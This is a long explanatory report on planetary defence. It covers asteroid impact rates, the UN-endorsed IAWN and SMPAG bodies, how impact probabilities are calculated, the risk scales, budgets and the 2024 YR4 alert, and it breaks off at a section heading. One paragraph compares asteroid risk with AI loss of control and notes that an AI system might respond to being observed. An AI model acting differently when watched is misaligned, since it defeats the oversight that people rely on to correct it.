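# Planetary Defence Coordination: How Governments Prepare for a Catastrophe with No Human Adversary, and How Far It Resembles AI Risk

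## The asteroid hazard and the two UN-endorsed bodies

Planetary defence is the work of finding asteroids and comets that may hit Earth, warning people, and preventing the impact or limiting its harm. It concerns near-Earth objects (NEOs), the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's. An asteroid usually counts as an NEO if its orbit comes within roughly 45 million kilometres of Earth's, according to the European Space Agency notice *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025). Most asteroids circle the Sun between Mars and Jupiter and never come that close, but collisions and the planets' gravity have moved some of them inward over billions of years.

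Two international bodies coordinate planetary defence. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) is a voluntary network of observers and modellers that detects threats and issues warnings. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG, pronounced "same page") is a forum of space agencies that recommends missions to deflect an asteroid, changing its orbit so that it misses Earth. The United Nations General Assembly endorsed both in December 2013, but neither can order a government to do anything.

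### What hits Earth, and how often

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across entered the atmosphere near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk at about 20 kilometres per second and exploded about 27 kilometres above the ground. No one had detected it beforehand. *Threats from space* (Remo and Haubold, 2014) puts its mass at about 13,000 tonnes. A body of that mass and speed carries $\frac{1}{2}mv^2 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{15}$ joules, or 0.6 megatons of TNT, close to the usual estimate of half a megaton for the explosion. The shock wave shattered windows and injured more than a thousand people, but killed no one.

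The Tunguska explosion of 1908, in a part of Siberia where hardly anyone lived, was much larger and left poorer evidence. Remo and Haubold give a range of 3 to 15 megatons. Boslough (2024), in *The threat from cosmic flotsam*, thinks several megatons likely and says the best data are the trees, which the blast knocked down over more than 2,000 square kilometres, the area of a large city with its suburbs. A table in Popular Science's *Yes, a killer asteroid could hit Earth* gives 10 megatons for an object of about 50 metres, so Tunguska is a reasonable example of an impact by an object that size.

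Nothing larger has hit Earth in recorded history, so the intervals for larger objects come from models. *NEOMOD 3* (2024), a statistical model of the NEO population, starts from the objects that surveys have detected, corrects for those they were bound to miss, and arrives at 20,000 ± 2,000 objects larger than 140 metres. The chance that any one of them hits Earth is a little over two in a billion per year. Multiplying the two numbers gives 42 to 52 impacts per million years, or one every 20,000 years or so. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) provides a rough check. It simulated five million NEOs and found a chance of four in a billion per object per year, which is within a factor of two of the *NEOMOD 3* figure but rests on just three simulated impacts.

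The damage from an asteroid impact rises steeply with the asteroid's size, because the energy depends on mass, which increases with the cube of the diameter. Scientific American's *Asteroid Collision*, drawing on a National Research Council report, gives an impact energy of 300 megatons for a 140-metre object. A one-kilometre object with the same speed and density would carry about 360 times as much. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth Asteroids* (2026), an object of 140 metres or more would devastate a region or a continent, and one larger than a kilometre could change the global climate. The Planetary Society's *Will an asteroid hit Earth* gives a loss of 70% of species for an asteroid the size of the one that ended the dinosaurs.

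| Diameter | Energy (megatons of TNT) | Average time between impacts | Damage | Figures from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m | 0.5 | 50 to 100 years | Broken windows, injuries | Boslough; The Planetary Society |
| 50 m | 10 | 1,000 to several thousand years | A city, if it strikes one | Popular Science; *NEOMOD 3*; Global Challenges Foundation |
| 140 m | 300 | about 20,000 years | A region or continent, millions of deaths | Scientific American; *NEOMOD 3*; Global Challenges Foundation |
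| 1 km | roughly 100,000 (scaled up from 140 m) | about 640,000 years | Global climate, possibly civilisation | *NEOMOD 3*; Global Challenges Foundation |
| 10 km | roughly 100 million (scaled up from 140 m) | about 100 million years | Mass extinction | Boslough; The Planetary Society |

Impact rates for small asteroids are uncertain. NEOMOD 3 predicts that an object over 10 metres hits Earth every 40 years, but the record of atmospheric fireballs suggests one every 10. The modellers call this a problem and suspect that they have assumed small asteroids to be more reflective, and therefore smaller, than they are. Sources also disagree about 50-metre objects. Popular Science gives one impact every 1,000 years, and Boslough gives one every 500 for an event of Tunguska's energy. NEOMOD 3 implies about 1,000 years for everything over 30 metres and about 14,000 for everything over 100, which would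 put 50 metres in the thousands. The Global Challenges Foundation quotes one impact per 1,000 years beside its example of a 100-metre asteroid, but in NEOMOD 3 that is the rate for objects of about 30 metres.

In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison assumed that the impact of an asteroid above some threshold diameter, between 0.5 and 3 kilometres, would kill a quarter of humanity. Boslough recounts that they arrived at an average of a few thousand deaths a year, although there is no direct evidence that an asteroid has ever killed anyone. A quarter of the 1994 population is about 1.4 billion people, so one such impact every 500,000 years averages 2,800 deaths a year. Nearly all of the expected harm comes from rare, large impacts that probably no one alive today will see. Finding the few large objects first therefore removes most of the assessed risk, and in 1998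 NASA set out to find 90% of those over a kilometre across. Boslough estimates that surveys have since cut the figure to about 100 deaths a year. He adds that newer simulations of airbursts may have raised it somewhat, since smaller asteroids could turn out to have global effects.

### How many remain unfound

ESA listed 43,112 known near-Earth asteroids and 125 comets on 16 November 2026. ESA's *Newsletter July 2026* (2026) put the asteroid count at 41,958 and forecast rapid growth now that the LSST, a large sky survey at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, had begun. The count has since risen at close to the pace of the first half of the year, so the forecast jump has not yet appeared.

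What share of the whole this represents depends on an estimate of the whole, and that is harder than it sounds. A telescope working in visible light measures how bright an asteroid is, and a big dark rock can look the same as a small pale one. Astronomers convert with the formula

$$D = \frac{1329\ \text{km}}{\sqrt{p}} \times 10^{-H/5}$$

where $D$ is the diameter, $H$ the absolute magnitude (intrinsic brightness, with lower numbers for brighter objects) and $p$ the fraction of light that the surface reflects. An object with $H = 22$ is about 140 metres across if it reflects 14% of the light, and about 305 metres if it reflects 3%. Both kinds of surface are common.

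Estimates of the share of near-Earth objects over 140 metres that have been found range from 36% to 57%. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) counts 11,373 found and about 14,000 still to find, which makes 45% found. NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, put the total at about 25,000 and the share found at 40%, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. *The Debiased Near-Earth Object Population from ATLAS Telescopes* (2024), which uses data from a set of telescopes that scan the sky for incoming asteroids, estimates a larger population of about 30,600, of which 36% were in the catalogue of February 2023. NASA's 2025 count would be 57% of the 20,000 objects estimated by NEOMOD 3. NASA's own figures fall in the middle, so probably a little more than half of these objects remain unfound.

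The US Congress had asked for 90% to be found by 2020. Remo and Haubold wrote that surveys had found only about 10% by July 2013. There has been progress since then, but probably less than the change in percentage suggests, because the older National Research Council estimate of the population, as printed in Scientific American, was about 100,000, four or five times the present estimates.

The search for near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre is nearly complete. NASA counts 874 found and expects about 50 more, while the ATLAS analysis puts the share found somewhat lower, at 88%. NASA (2023) estimates that astronomers have found less than 1% of the smallest objects, which number in the tens of millions and include Chelyabinsk-sized bodies. ESA says that no known object is a cause for concern for the foreseeable future. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* offers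 modest reassurance that the undiscovered objects travel on much the same kinds of orbit as the known ones, unless every survey so far shares an unnoticed bias.

### No human adversary

An asteroid has no intent and does not respond to being observed. Boslough says that knowing about an object through a survey does not change the probability of a collision and only creates the chance to act, and he compares this to looking both ways before crossing the street. Detection is therefore simpler in one respect than watching a hostile army, which may use camouflage and feints or change its plans when it learns what the watchers know. Astronomers can publish every orbit they calculate because an asteroid cannot react to the information.

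No state gains from the hazard. Nobody sends asteroids or profits from there being more of them, and before anyone knows where an object will come down, every government has the same reason to want it found. People's responses to an asteroid can still lead to conflict. Remo and Haubold worry that an airburst over a tense region could look like an act of war; sensors have recorded dozens of explosions of a kiloton or more since 2000. A spacecraft able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also, in principle, push one towards it.

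Loss of control over AI is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. These systems would come from AI developers, the companies or other bodies that train the most capable models. People compare loss of control with an asteroid impact because no government would want it, its effects could reach countries that had no part in causing it, and early warning might help a great deal. The comparison is limited because people build AI systems and profit from them, and such a system might respond to being observed.

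### From a conference to a resolution

The UN's involvement began with a conference on near-Earth objects at its New York headquarters in 1995. A UN space conference in Vienna in 1999 recommended further work. In 2001 the Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), where UN member states work out their cooperation in space, set up an Action Team on Near-Earth Objects to review existing efforts, identify gaps and propose better coordination.

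It divided the problem into finding dangerous objects, planning a response (civil defence as well as deflection) and carrying out that response if the threat warranted it. Its main proposals were a warning network linking existing institutions and an advisory group of space agencies. The COPUOS subcommittee for science and technology took up the recommendations at its session in Vienna from 11 to 22 February 2013. The Chelyabinsk asteroid exploded on the fifth day of the session. The team had already been at work for more than a decade, so the explosion did not inspire its proposals, though it may have helped their reception.

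COPUOS endorsed the recommendations that June, and the General Assembly followed with resolution 68/75 on 11 December 2013. Both bodies came into being in 2014, according to SpaceRef's *UNOOSA Report*, a summary of the work of the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs (UNOOSA), which promotes the peaceful use of space. According to the summary, the arrangement is meant to ensure that countries with little capacity to predict an impact, especially developing countries, hear of a threat along with everyone else. IAWN is a collaboration, coordinated by NASA, among institutions that were mostly doing the work already, so the Global Challenges Foundation's term for the two bodies, "specialised agencies", makes them sound weightier than they are.

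Observatories send asteroid positions to the Minor Planet Center, which acts as a clearing house. Three computing centres (one at NASA, one at ESA, and the NEO Dynamic Site) independently calculate orbits and the chance of impact. If the chance rises above an agreed threshold, 1% for an object larger than 10 metres, IAWN notifies UNOOSA, which passes the notice to every member state. It first did so in January 2025, for the asteroid 2024 YR4. UNOOSA is also SMPAG's secretariat. For larger objects, SMPAG, which ESA chairs, studies whether a spacecraft could examine, deflect or destroy the asteroid and, according to ESA's *About asteroids and Planetary Defence*, recommends a course of action to decision-makers. Governments and their space agencies make the decision and control the spacecraft.

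In December 2024 the General Assembly proclaimed 2029 the International Year of Asteroid Awareness and Planetary Defence. It chose the year because Apophis, an asteroid about 375 metres across, will safely pass some 32,000 kilometres from Earth on 13 April 2029. Apophis will come closer than many communications satellites and will be visible to the naked eye under clear skies.

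## How the warning network finds asteroids and calculates the chance of impact

### From a moving dot to a named asteroid

The asteroid 2024 YR4, the subject of IAWN's first notice, went from a telescope image to an official name in twelve hours. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) gives the times. At 05:43 UTC on 27 December 2024, an ATLAS telescope at Rio Hurtado in Chile took the first of four images showing a point of light moving against the stars. Its speed was 23 arcseconds a minute (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), fast enough to cross the width of the full Moon in about 80 minutes. Three hours later the ATLAS team sent the four positions to the Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

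Astronomers call such a short series of positions a tracklet. A tracklet shows that something is moving but gives little information about its distance, because a slow object nearby and a fast one further off can cross the sky at the same rate. The Minor Planet Center scores each tracklet with a program called digest2 and posts the likely NEOs on its public NEO Confirmation Page, where observatories anywhere can see which objects need measuring. Within twelve hours, telescopes in Arizona, Japan and Australia had measured the new object again, and the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona had found it in images from the day before. At 17:27 the Center announced it as 2024 YR4. All three calculation centres then reported a possible impact on 22 December 2032.

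Most of this work ends without any such warning. *Improving the discovery of near-Earth objects with machine-learning methods* (2025) counted 36,046 candidates on the confirmation page between March 2019 and the end of 2024. Of these, 19,019 were new NEOs and 9,306 were new objects on other kinds of orbit; the rest included known asteroids. That is about 3,300 new NEOs a year, close to the 3,000 reported in SMPAG's *Summary of the 25th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025).

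Follow-up has to be quick because a small asteroid is bright enough to measure only while it is near. 2024 YR4 passed Earth at a distance of about 830,000 km two days before ATLAS found it. Telescopes with mirrors of about 2 metres followed it until early February 2025, after which only the largest telescopes on the ground could see it. The Very Large Telescope in Chile made the last detection from the ground on 23 March, when the asteroid was 10,000 times fainter than on the night of its discovery. After that, only the James Webb Space Telescope could see it. The next chance to observe it from the ground comes in 2028.

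Astronomers can refine an asteroid's orbit using images taken before its discovery. In late 2004 the calculated chance that Apophis would hit Earth in 2029 reached almost 3%, then fell within days when astronomers found the asteroid in archived images taken three months before its discovery. In *2024 YR4*, the independent researchers Deen and Lam (2026) report searching survey images from 2016, eight years before that asteroid's discovery, and finding a faint trail that might be 2024 YR4. If it was, the asteroid would pass 22,001 ± 49 km from the centre of the Moon in 2032. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) gives a distance of 22,900 ± 800 km, based on measurements the Webb telescope made in February 2026. The two results differ by little more than one standard error, so the trail was probably the asteroid.

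### How a probability comes out of an uncertain orbit

Six numbers describe an orbit at a given moment. To find them, a computer starts with a rough orbit, calculates where the asteroid should have appeared at the time of each observation, and adjusts the six numbers until the mismatch is as small as possible. The quantity that it minimises is

$$Q = \sum_i \left(\frac{O_i - C_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

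where $O_i$ is an observed coordinate, $C_i$ the calculated one and $\sigma_i$ the expected measuring error. The ATLAS positions of 2024 YR4 had errors of about 0.2 arcseconds. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ gives good measurements more influence than poor ones, so the result depends partly on how well the observers judge their own errors.

Because every measurement has some error, many slightly different orbits fit the observations almost as well as the best one. These orbits form a region that is usually very long and very thin, and specialists call its long axis the line of variations. Astronomers soon know the plane of an orbit well, but they know less about where on the orbit the asteroid will be on a distant date, because a small error in the orbital period adds up with every lap. An asteroid that moves at 30 km per second and runs one minute late is 1,800 km behind its predicted position.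 Deen and Lam calculated where 2024 YR4 could have been in the sky in September 2016, and found a region about 2,170 arcseconds long, which is more than the width of the full Moon, and a quarter of an arcsecond wide.

The simplest way to get a probability is to draw thousands of orbits at random from the region, follow each one forward, and count the hits. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for the Moon in *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, before the Webb measurements of 2026. Of their 10,000 simulated orbits, 426 hit the Moon, a chance of 4.26%, with an error of about 0.2 percentage points from the random sampling. *The Potential Danger to Satellites due to Ejecta* (2025) had found a consistent 4.1 ± 0.2% in a separate simulation.

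Counting hits works badly when the chance of impact is small. To expect a single hit at odds of 3 in 10 million, a centre would have to follow more than three million copies of one asteroid. The centres therefore use more efficient searches. ESA's software, Aegis, places sample orbits along the line of variations, follows them for the next 100 years, and looks for stretches of the line that lead to Earth, as *The fall of asteroid 2024 XA1 and the location of possible meteorites* (2025) explains. A set of orbits that fits the observations and ends in an impact is called a "virtual impactor". Most virtual impactors are ruled out once better data come in.

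Roa, Farnocchia and Chesley (2021), in *A novel approach to asteroid impact monitoring and hazard assessment*, begin by assuming an impact. They add an invented observation, which places the asteroid at Earth on the date in question, to the real ones and fit the orbit again. If an orbit can match both the invented observation and the real ones, an impact is possible. The program then samples densely around that orbit and weights each sample by how well it fits the real data. The method finds 99% of possible impacts that have a 3 in 10 million chance of happening. It also accounts for forces other than gravity, such as the faint push that a rotating asteroid gets from the heat it gives off.

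Some asteroids leave no time for this process. Astronomers may discover an object a few metres across only hours before it hits, before it has a name. ESA runs another program, Meerkat, that checks candidates while they are still on the confirmation page. If one might hit Earth, Meerkat passes the tracklet to Aegis, which projects the asteroid's path 30 days ahead and calculates the strip of ground below it.

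### Why the chance often rises before it falls to zero

Suppose that on the day of a possible impact the asteroid could be anywhere along a strip 1,000,000 km long, that the strip runs through Earth, and that every point on it is equally likely. Earth is 12,742 km wide, so the chance of impact is

$$\frac{12{,}742}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1.3\%$$

New observations then shrink the strip to 400,000 km. If Earth is still inside, the chance is 12,742 / 400,000, or about 3.2%. The chance rises because Earth takes up a larger share of the places where the asteroid could be, not because the asteroid's path has changed. If the next observations shrink the strip further and leave Earth outside it, the chance is zero.

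The rise from 1.3% to 3.2% does not make a further rise any more likely than the 3.2% already implies. When the strip shrinks to 400,000 km, Earth has about a 40% chance of staying inside it, which raises the chance of impact to 3.2%, and a 60% chance of falling outside it, which lowers the chance of impact to almost zero. Forty per cent of 3.2% is 1.3%, so on average the new observations do not change the chance of impact. Out of 78 asteroids that each start at 1.3%, about 31 would climb to 3.2%, and only one would hit.

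The example assumes a uniform spread and ignores Earth's gravity. The likely positions cluster near the middle of the strip and thin out gradually towards its ends, so the chance depends on where in the strip Earth lies, and it usually fades to a negligible number before the centres drop it. Gravity bends the paths of passing asteroids inwards, which makes Earth a larger target. For an asteroid approaching at 15 km per second, the target is about 25% wider, which would raise the 1.3% to 1.6%.

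2024 YR4 followed the same course. Its chance of hitting Earth peaked at 3.1% before further observations ruled out an impact. Its chance of hitting the Moon rose from 3.8% to 4.3% with Webb data from May 2025, then fell to zero when measurements in February 2026 cut the uncertainty in its 2032 path from about 23,000 km to 720 km.

The centres' published lists of possible impacts therefore consist mostly of asteroids that astronomers have observed only briefly. *Dozens of virtual impactor orbits eliminated* (2020) found that 97% of the 1,004 objects on NASA's list in April 2020 had an observation record shorter than 47 days.

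### How independent the three centres are

The Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS), at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, runs an impact-monitoring program called Sentry. ESA's NEO Coordination Centre, near Rome, runs another, called Aegis. NEODyS runs a third, Clomon-2, which was developed at the University of Pisa. Each publishes its own risk list, so a mistake in one program should show up as a difference between the lists.

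The published checks are reassuring. *Completeness of Impact Monitoring* (2018) compared the lists from Clomon-2 and Sentry for April 2018. Most of the differences came from technical choices in the calculation and concerned very unlikely impacts, with a probability of around one in a billion for the most visible gap. Disagreements about impacts this unlikely would not affect any warning.

ESA's results are probably not completely independent of the other two, although *The Aegis Orbit Determination and Impact Monitoring System* (2024) describes them that way. An Italian company, SpaceDyS, develops and maintains Aegis under contract to ESA. According to *Use of the Semilinear Method to predict the Impact Corridor on Ground* (2020), the same company was also maintaining Clomon-2 for ESA in 2020. Two programs maintained by one firm may share assumptions, so the most valuable comparison is between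 the European results and NASA's. There is no such comparison for comets, because ESA takes its comet orbits from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

All three centres also start from the same observations, so a bad position would mislead them all. Observers guard against this by rechecking the images. While the odds for 2024 YR4 were high, the ATLAS team confirmed its first measurements, and the Catalina Sky Survey remeasured its early images with software made for trailed objects. The data are also public, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. *A practical re-weighting scheme of data fitting* (2026) did so for 2024 YR4, using a different rule for weighting the observations and a different method for calculating the probability.

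### The Torino and Palermo scales

How worrying a possible impact is depends on the damage it would do as well as its probability, so a 1% chance of losing a region matters more than a 1% chance of a broken window. The Torino scale, meant for the public, combines the probability and energy of an impact into a whole number from 0 to 10. Zero means no real hazard, and 1 means a routine discovery that deserves more observation. Levels 2 to 4 call for attention from astronomers, 5 to 7 are threatening, and 8 to 10 are for certain collisions, with damage that ranges from local to global.

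Scores above 1 are very rare. Deen and Lam list only three: 2004 VD17, at level 2 for three months in 2006; Apophis, at level 4 for a week in 2004; and 2024 YR4, at level 3. Apophis and 2024 YR4 both peaked at an impact probability of about 3%, but Apophis scored higher because it is several times larger than 2024 YR4, which is between 40 and 100 metres across.

An object smaller than about 20 metres scores 0 on the public scale even if it is certain to hit. That is sensible for most such objects, but the Chelyabinsk asteroid was only about 20 metres across. IAWN can issue notices for objects as small as 10 metres, so governments could receive an official warning about an object that scores 0.

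The Torino scale also takes little account of how far off the impact is. Specialists use the Palermo scale, which compares the threat with the ordinary risk of being hit by something just as large in the meantime:

$$PS = \log_{10}\frac{P}{f_B \, T}, \qquad f_B = 0.03\,E^{-0.8}$$

$P$ is the impact probability, $T$ the number of years until the impact, $E$ the energy in megatons and $f_B$ the yearly rate of impacts of at least that energy. A score of 0 means the threat equals the background, −2 means 1% of it, and +1 means ten times as much.

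For a 50-metre asteroid with an energy of 10 megatons, the Palermo scale's formula gives a background rate of 0.0048 impacts a year, or one every 210 years. That is equivalent to a 3.8% chance over eight years. If the asteroid has a 1.3% chance of hitting in eight years, its score is $\log_{10}(0.013/0.038)$, about −0.5. At 3.2% the score would be about −0.1. More recent estimates of the background rate are lower. At one impact in 1,000 years, the same 1.3% chance would score +0.2, so the Palermo scale probably understates how unusual a threat from a small asteroid is.

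### IAWN's members, rules and campaigns

Nearly all the observatories and centres in this chain belong to universities, space agencies or private owners rather than to IAWN. They join the network by signing a voluntary statement of intent, which has no legal force. IAWN had 61 signatories from 28 countries in February 2025 (Fast, 2025, *International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) Update*). By October it had 81. Publicity about 2024 YR4 may have contributed to the increase, since the alert came at the start of that period.

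Kelly Fast of NASA coordinates the network, and a steering committee sets its rules. At a meeting in Vienna in February 2026, the committee decided that applicants for membership must normally show a substantial contribution, according to IAWN's *Summary* (2026). Observers need a station code from the Minor Planet Center and a record of regular, high-quality measurements. Others can qualify through work such as calculating orbits or studying asteroids' physical properties, with peer-reviewed papers as one form of evidence. The committee can make exceptions for recognised experts, and it reviews members' contributions after they join. It also named the three calculation centres and the Minor Planet Center as the official contacts for questions about orbits.

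IAWN mostly adds coordination to its members' own work. When 2024 YR4 had become so faint that only a few large telescopes could see it, observers used the network to share what they had scheduled and already measured. This avoided duplicate work, but IAWN deliberately kept some overlap so that no result would depend on a single observatory. It is hard to say how much longer the alert would have lasted without this coordination, because the large telescopes would probably have observed the asteroid anyway, though perhaps on the same nights.

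Between alerts, the network runs practice observing campaigns in which many observatories measure the same object. The seventh, from 16 September to 30 October 2025, covered 2025 FA22, an asteroid about a hundred metres across that had briefly reached level 1 on the Torino scale. It had 130 participants and produced more than 28,000 observations. The next, from late November 2025 to late January 2026, covered 3I/ATLAS, a comet from outside the solar system. More than 170 people attended its preparatory workshop.

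The comet also attracted many people who were not astronomers, and in February 2026 the steering committee decided to restrict future campaigns to IAWN members and affiliates of member institutions. People with relevant expertise can still join case by case. The decision makes sense for a campaign that tests measurement accuracy, and the committee stressed data quality in the same discussion. But it narrows one of the few ways newcomers could learn the work alongside professionals. The orbits and risk lists remain public.

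The committee also decided that it does not have to issue a formal alert for an asteroid that may hit the Moon. It would publish the information through its usual channels, and might do more if the impact threatened people there. Its largest planned effort is to observe Apophis in three phases before the asteroid approaches Earth in April 2029.

### Rubin and NEO Surveyor

Two American telescopes, the Rubin Observatory in Chile and NEO Surveyor, should find many of the undiscovered asteroids. Rubin, which the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy fund, photographs the sky in visible light. Matthew Payne, the director of the Minor Planet Center, told SMPAG in October 2025 that the Center was ready for a tenfold increase in data by 2028, as the two telescopes come into use.

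The weak point may lie earlier in the chain, because a better telescope adds little to the warning system until its detections reach the people who do the follow-up. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026) searched Rubin's early data from eight nights in July 2025 for detections that Rubin's software had failed to link to any object. It compared them with 1.58 million known asteroid orbits and found seven known NEOs. Nobody had sent these detections to the Minor Planet Center. A simple filter would have caught them, since a program that rates how likely a moving object is to be an NEO gave every one of them between 81% and 100%. The sample was small and came from before the main survey, and the observatory may since have fixed the problem.

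NASA is building NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, to meet Congress's 2005 order to find 90% of NEOs over 140 metres. Infrared light helps to tell a large dark asteroid from a small pale one, because dark rock absorbs more sunlight and gives it off as heat. The telescope will sit about 1.5 million km from Earth, in the direction of the Sun, and scan its search area roughly every 13 days, according to *The Roman Space Telescope as a Planetary Defense Asset* (2025). It will also look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can. The Chelyabinsk asteroid came from that direction, and so did 2024 YR4, which ATLAS found only after it had passed Earth.

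The Space Review's *An asteroid's threatened impact may still impact planetary defense* (2025) reported that the spacecraft could launch in autumn 2027 at the earliest. NASA (2026) released a picture in late October of a technician inspecting its six-metre sunshade, so at least some of the hardware has been built.

### How far the network depends on the United States

Detection depends almost completely on the United States. The vast majority of candidates on the confirmation page come from three surveys run by American universities, Pan-STARRS, Catalina and ATLAS, though some ATLAS telescopes are abroad. The Minor Planet Center is also American. Calculation and follow-up are spread more evenly among countries. If American funding stopped, Europe could still calculate orbits and measure known asteroids with its own large telescopes, but the network would find few new asteroids.

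A small sign of this came in October 2025, when SMPAG met during a US government shutdown and NASA was not represented. SMPAG received Fast's report on IAWN as a recording.

NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) put planetary defence at a modest $304.2 million for fiscal 2026. Of that, $266.3 million was for one spacecraft, NEO Surveyor, which left $37.9 million for everything else. The supplement projected that the total would fall to $81 million in 2028, mainly because the spacecraft would be finished by then.

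Dreier's *The FY 2027 NASA budget request* (2026) reports that the White House's request for fiscal 2027, published in April 2026, would cut NASA's science budget by 46% but still pay for NEO Surveyor. Planetary science, the division that pays for planetary defence, would lose 26.2%. The request left out the previous year's figures, so nobody outside NASA could work out what this meant for the ground-based surveys. The House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* (2026) lists comparisons at that level of detail as unknown.

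Congress has shown little support for the cuts. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved at least $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor and $6 billion for all NASA science, according to *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*. Smith (2026) reported in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* that a Senate subcommittee proposed $7.43 billion for science on 12 November, compared with the $3.9 billion requested. By then, six weeks into the fiscal year, neither chamber had passed a bill. NEO Surveyor looks fairly safe, since the White House and the House committee both want to fund it. The request gives no such explicit protection to the older ground-based surveys, which find nearly all new asteroids today.

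## From a 1% chance to a notice to every government: asteroid 2024 YR4

### The agreed thresholds

IAWN and SMPAG agreed in advance how likely and how large a possible impact must be before anyone acts on it, with separate thresholds for warning governments, for civil preparedness and for planning a space mission. SMPAG accepted these criteria in Vienna on 1 February 2017, and COPUOS received them that month in IAWN and SMPAG's *Status report* (2017). SMPAG reviewed them in October.

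| Action | Impact probability | Size | Absolute magnitude, if size is unknown | Time until impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAWN warns governments | above 1% | over 10 m | 28 | no limit |
| Civil preparedness planning begins | above 10% | over 20 m | 27 | within 20 years |
| SMPAG begins planning mission options | above 1% | over 50 m | 26 | within 50 years |

SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* describes the 1% threshold as a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late to act. SMPAG also wanted a figure that the public and governments could understand, and it expected an occasional alert to show that IAWN was working. The paper bases the 10-metre limit on potential damage, since most larger objects could send a blast wave or fragments to the ground.

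Civil preparedness planning starts later, at a 10% chance of impact, because emergency planners need to know the risk corridor, the strip of Earth's surface where the asteroid could come down. Waiting for 10% probably narrows the corridor less than SMPAG suggests. At that probability, the strip of space where the asteroid could be is still about ten times as long as Earth is wide, so the corridor crosses a whole side of the planet. It usually shrinks to one region only when an impact is close to certain. SMPAG set the minimum asteroid size for this planning as low as 20 metres because of the damage at Chelyabinsk.

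Mission planning starts at a 1% chance of impact, the same threshold as the warning, but SMPAG does not expect anyone to launch a spacecraft against an asteroid of 10 or 20 metres. The 50-year horizon leaves time to send a probe first, which could put a radio transponder on the asteroid so that astronomers could track it more precisely.

Astronomers rarely know an asteroid's size in the first weeks, so the criteria let them use its brightness instead. SMPAG set generous magnitude limits by assuming a dark surface, to be on the safe side. An object of magnitude 26 is 50 metres across if its surface reflects about 3% of the sunlight that hits it, but about 22 metres across if it reflects 14%.

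Because the thresholds are fixed in advance, officials only have to check whether an asteroid meets them. Otherwise they would have to judge under pressure whether a small chance of impact was worth reporting worldwide, and might worry about embarrassment, panic, or superiors who did not want the news. Governments can also take the absence of an IAWN notice to mean that no known object has met the thresholds. The drawback is that a trivial difference between two calculations can determine whether an asteroid meets them.

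### A month of rising odds

Within days of the discovery of 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, the three centres that calculate impact risk briefly gave it different ratings on the Torino scale. Borzych (2025) reviewed the episode for NASA in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, after interviewing 36 specialists and reading about 900 emails. He reports that the centres first put the chance of an impact in 2032 at about 0.05%, with results within 20% of one another. ESA's and NEODyS's figures were slightly higher than NASA's, so they rated the asteroid 1 while NASA rated it 0. By 30 December, more observations had settled the rating at 1.

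Two or three asteroids reach level 1 each year, so this was only slightly unusual. Larry Denneau, the ATLAS astronomer who had reported 2024 YR4, did not learn until mid-January that it had become a concern.

The chance of impact then kept rising. According to IAWN (2025), the three centres compared their work when the figure was around 0.5%. They checked how much weight each team gave to each measurement, which measurements it had thrown out, and how far timing errors could affect the orbit. All three centres' estimates passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and the centres made the result official only then.

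The three teams waited to publish until they had dealt with the differences between their results in private. Richard Moissl, who heads ESA's planetary defence office, later praised this for keeping the public messages clear. The delay did little harm because the possible impact was almost eight years away, but it would be a bad practice for an asteroid due within a week. It also makes the three published results a little less independent than they look, because each team had seen the others' numbers.

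The timing was awkward. Wildfires in Los Angeles destroyed the homes of 150 people who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and forced the laboratory to shut down its server. A new US administration took office on 20 January, and its staff did not know the notification procedures. In those circumstances, it helped a good deal to have a rule already in place and two more centres in Europe.

### The first official notice

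IAWN sent its notice to UNOOSA and SMPAG on 29 January, the only real use of the procedure so far. UNOOSA forwarded it the next day in a circular to the delegations of all 193 UN member states. NASA separately informed other parts of the US government.

IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) gave the chance of impact as 1.3%. It estimated the asteroid's size at 40 to 90 metres and warned that one at the upper end of that range could cause blast damage up to 50 km from the impact point. The risk corridor ran across the eastern Pacific, northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa, the Arabian Sea and South Asia. The notice was the first real one of its kind, and it twice misnames the asteroid as 2025 YR4.

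IAWN also told governments that astronomers could follow the asteroid until early April 2025 and then not again until June 2028. It said the chance of impact might rise to "a couple tens of percent" by April, but would more likely drop below 1%. Slides that IAWN (2025) published a few days later show the simulations behind such estimates, with a worst case above 20%. The forecast was probably the most useful part of the notice, because it prepared readers for a rise that would otherwise have looked like bad news about the asteroid itself.

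The 2017 criteria cover when to warn but not when to send an update, so IAWN's steering committee set its own rules for updates on 4 February, six days after the notice. It decided to send one if the chance of impact rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view in April.

### SMPAG's decision to wait

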